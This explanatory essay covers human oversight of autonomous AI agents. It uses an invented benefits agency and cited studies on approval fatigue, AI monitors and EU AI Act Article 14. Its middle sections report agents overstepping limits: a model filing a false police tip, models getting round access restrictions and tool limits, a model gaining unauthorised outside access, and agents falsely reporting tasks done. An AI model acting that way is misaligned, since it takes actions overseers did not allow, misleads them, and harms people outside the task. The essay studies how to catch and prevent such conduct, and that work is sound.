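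A pause can also hurt claimants if they have to wait for money while staff work through the backlog. The agency should keep paying existing benefits and, where the law allows, keep acting on recommendations to grant. It should also know from its tests without the system how accurately caseworkers decide refusals by hand. If they are less accurate than the system, the agency should bring in help from other offices before the pause begins, or postpone all but urgent refusals until that help arrives.

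## Can people oversee AI agents that act on their own?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. It plans the steps of a task, uses tools such as email or a database, and changes its plan based on the results. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) add that agents work with only limited or intermittent human oversight. The reviews and tests described so far depend on a recommendation that a caseworker can compare with the claimant's documents, but an agent may carry out dozens of small actions without producing one.

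Suppose the invented benefits agency uses an agent to prepare claims. The agent reads the claim form, asks the employer for payslips, writes to the claimant about missing documents and updates the income on file. If each claim takes 30 actions, 10,000 claims a month involve 300,000 actions. With 1,000 hours, the caseworkers would have 12 seconds to check each action, and the agent would have to wait for every check.

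### When every step looks harmless

Suppose a claimant has applied for a disability benefit but not told her employer that she is ill. The agent has permission to read her file, ask employers for payslips, and use the agency's standard letter, which names the benefit. When it sends the letter, the employer learns of her illness, and the agency cannot undo that disclosure. A caseworker who saw only the request "send standard letter to employer" would probably have approved it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself.

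Other harms appear only over many actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. But over a week it mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would never have chosen this result. Similarly, a benefits agent that closed every claim after ten days without a reply could close the claims of people who didn't reply because they were in hospital.

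Baum and colleagues argue that a person who checks every action of an agent loses the advantage of using one, while a person who reviews patterns afterwards finds some harms too late. Whether a later review is too late depends on the harm. If the agency's monitoring team notices the closed claims within a week, the agency can reopen them and pay the arrears, but a claimant may have missed a rent payment by then.

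### How carefully do people read approval requests?

The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask permission before it acts. The best figures on how people respond come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests, and the company's figure for August 2026 is 97%. Like VioGén's 95%, these rates prove little on their own, because most of the commands were probably safe.

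*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment similar to showing airport screeners images of fake weapons to test their attention. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, the experiment changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the request. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

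The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, a detection rate of 5% for obvious dangers is so low that a benefits agency should not rely on step-by-step approval without testing its own staff.

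Many users avoid approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, even though approving it lets the agent run everything in the script.

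People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, against 3% of requests for single actions. Some may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% does not measure how well they notice danger. But plans come up less often and show what the agent is trying to achieve. A caseworker could judge "ask the employer for three payslips and recalculate her income" more easily than 30 separate database commands.

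Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, new users fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The study, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent, though some may only be changing default settings they dislike. Watching and interrupting may work for a programmer with one agent on the screen, but it would work less well for a caseworker whose agent is handling several hundred claims at once.

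### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them, though it had none. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

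The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed two days later. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the cases to have had "minimal real-world impact".

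In one case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting off access is more dependable than changing the training because it works whatever the model does.

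Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious case. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's partner had misconfigured the test, so the model had internet access although its instructions said it did not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed this one. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator.

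The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar or worse severity. A person working 140 hours a month and spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 91 years to review them all. Anthropic had recorded what its model did in January, but for seven months nobody knew which record to read. A benefits agency with 300,000 agent actions a month would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

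### Limits fixed in advance

Baum and colleagues turn the anticipatory role from Baum and Laux's classification into a method for overseeing agents, which they call anticipatory oversight. The person responsible sets the agent's limits in a written document and revises it after inspecting what the agent did. The document has four kinds of content.

| Content | What the benefits agency could write |
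|---|---|
| Purposes | Complete the file so that a caseworker can decide the claim. Accuracy comes before speed |
| Permissions | The agent may request payslips and draft letters. It may not close a claim, change a payment or tell an employer which benefit is involved |
| Considerations | Illness, disability or poor command of the language may explain a late reply |
| Triggers for handing over to a person | Two documents conflict, a claimant mentions an emergency, or the agent has written three times without an answer |

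A manager can leave much of this unwritten when giving the job to a new caseworker, who has training and experience of the office and can say whether she has understood it. Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot rely on an agent for any of this, so people must state their expectations explicitly. They do not expect a complete list. When the research leader sees whose meetings the agent declined, she discovers a priority she had never written down and adds it.

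A written limit on an AI agent is useful only if something enforces it. An agent told not to change payments may misread the instruction or work around it, but it cannot make changes through the payment system if its account has no access to that system. An agency should therefore enforce its most important limits through access rights, and keep written instructions for matters that need interpretation, such as why a reply is late.

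The obvious objection is that nobody can foresee every harm. Revision helps later claimants, but not the first person harmed by a mistake. Testing the agent on invented claims would reveal some gaps before it writes to real people. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that an agency could adopt their method just for show, with a document that nobody applies and inspections that nobody takes seriously. The method requires regular time and attention, and they warn that a person without support will fail at it even if the technology works.

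They also cite a study in which testers attacked AI agents and found eleven kinds of failure. In some cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not. An inspector who reads only the agent's own reports would miss this. Baum and colleagues conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if people cannot properly express, inspect and revise its limits.

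Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's limits must answer for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. To answer means to explain and justify, and blame follows only if the explanation fails. This helps protect against the "moral crumple zone", because questions go to the official who wrote the agent's permissions instead of the caseworker who happened to receive an alert. But the account covers one person supervising agents. Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it applies where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge, and a public authority usually involves both.

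### Approval only for what nobody can undo

An agency could let the agent take reversible steps freely and require approval for the rest. In interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners consider whether they can undo an action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Time and fatigue also affected how closely they monitored the agent, which is a good reason to ask for their approval less often.

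The saving could be large. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's study, reports that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, the benefits agency would have 2,400 actions to approve each month and 25 minutes for each. The real number would be higher, because sending one letter per claim already means 10,000 irreversible actions. Approving those letters alone, at six minutes each, would take all 1,000 hours.

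It is difficult to decide which steps are irreversible. A programmer might wrongly class a change to an income figure as reversible because a caseworker can correct it in seconds. If another system reads a wrong figure overnight and stops a payment, correcting the figure does not undo the week the claimant spent without money. Reversible steps can also lead to harm before the agent reaches the step that needs approval. For example, the agent may have left a crucial document out of the file before a caseworker reads the draft refusal letter.

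The approval must also apply to what the agent actually does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", where the action taken differs from the one the user approved. For a letter, the caseworker should see the final text and the recipient's name, and the software should send exactly that version. The software should also hold the letter until the caseworker approves it. An instruction to stop before the last step is not enough, as the case of the government website that received forms from Anthropic's model shows.

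### AI systems that watch agents

Another AI system might be able to review 300,000 actions if people cannot. Claude Code's "auto mode" passes riskier actions to a separate AI check, which allows or blocks them. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not fall in longer sessions.

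The check is given the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect its decision. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

If these rates held for the benefits agent and 300 of its 300,000 monthly actions were harmful, the check would stop about 249 harmful actions and about 1,200 harmless ones. Caseworkers could spend 40 minutes on each blocked action. If they instead had to approve every action themselves and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, they would stop only 41. Rates from programming may not apply to benefits, but an agency could measure its own by planting harmful actions in invented claims.

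The remaining 51 harmful actions would go ahead without anyone reviewing them. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a general instruction to tidy up some work does not authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history. Similarly, an instruction to "complete the file" might not authorise a benefits agent to contact a claimant's doctor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

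An AI monitor may also share the agent's weaknesses, especially if the same company makes both. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for the cybersecurity incidents, and the search missed the transcripts from January. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude did much better after Anthropic improved the model and the oversight tools, which included a second agent acting as "CEO". But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same arrangement lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A monitor that works in one setting therefore needs to be tested again in each new one.

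Oversight also depends on what happens after an action is blocked. In auto mode, the agent is normally instructed to find a safer way, and the decision passes to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This is convenient for programming, but it gives an agent that tends to work around restrictions several more attempts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter monitor that Anthropic built for testing models. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The stricter design suits an agent that can affect somebody's benefits.

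### Does Article 14 leave room for agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act makes assumptions that do not hold for agents: that a system has clear boundaries when an organisation starts to use it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each human actor has a distinct role. They consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. The conflict is greatest with the requirement that people be able to override an output in any particular situation, because a caseworker, for example, cannot override a letter that an agent has sent and an employer has already opened.

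They also note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that only requested missing documents might qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks. Article 14 would then not apply to it, even though its letters could reveal a claimant's illness.

Baum and colleagues reply that anticipatory oversight can help to satisfy Article 14. Comparing the agent's records with the written limits helps people monitor it and notice anomalies. Including the reasons for the limits helps people interpret what the agent did. People are better able to override or stop the agent if they can revise the limits and if automatic triggers return control to a person. Baum and colleagues do not link any of their requirements to awareness of automation bias, which somebody who inspects long records of mostly correct actions is likely to need.

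The reply succeeds only in part. Baum and colleagues present advance limits as an addition to intervention, so an agency that wrote careful limits but could not halt the agent would still fail. They also think current agents probably do not meet their conditions. In their view, whether using such an agent would break Article 14 depends on the case. It is also unsettled whether an agency that writes its own limits "substantially modifies" the system, which would give it the provider's duties as well.

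Setting limits in advance does not solve the problem under the GDPR either, because an official who writes limits in January cannot have considered the data in a claim that arrives in March. The benefits agency could let an AI agent collect the documents, but a caseworker would still have to decide each refusal unless a law authorises automated refusals. The caseworker should base that decision on the original documents, not the agent's summary.
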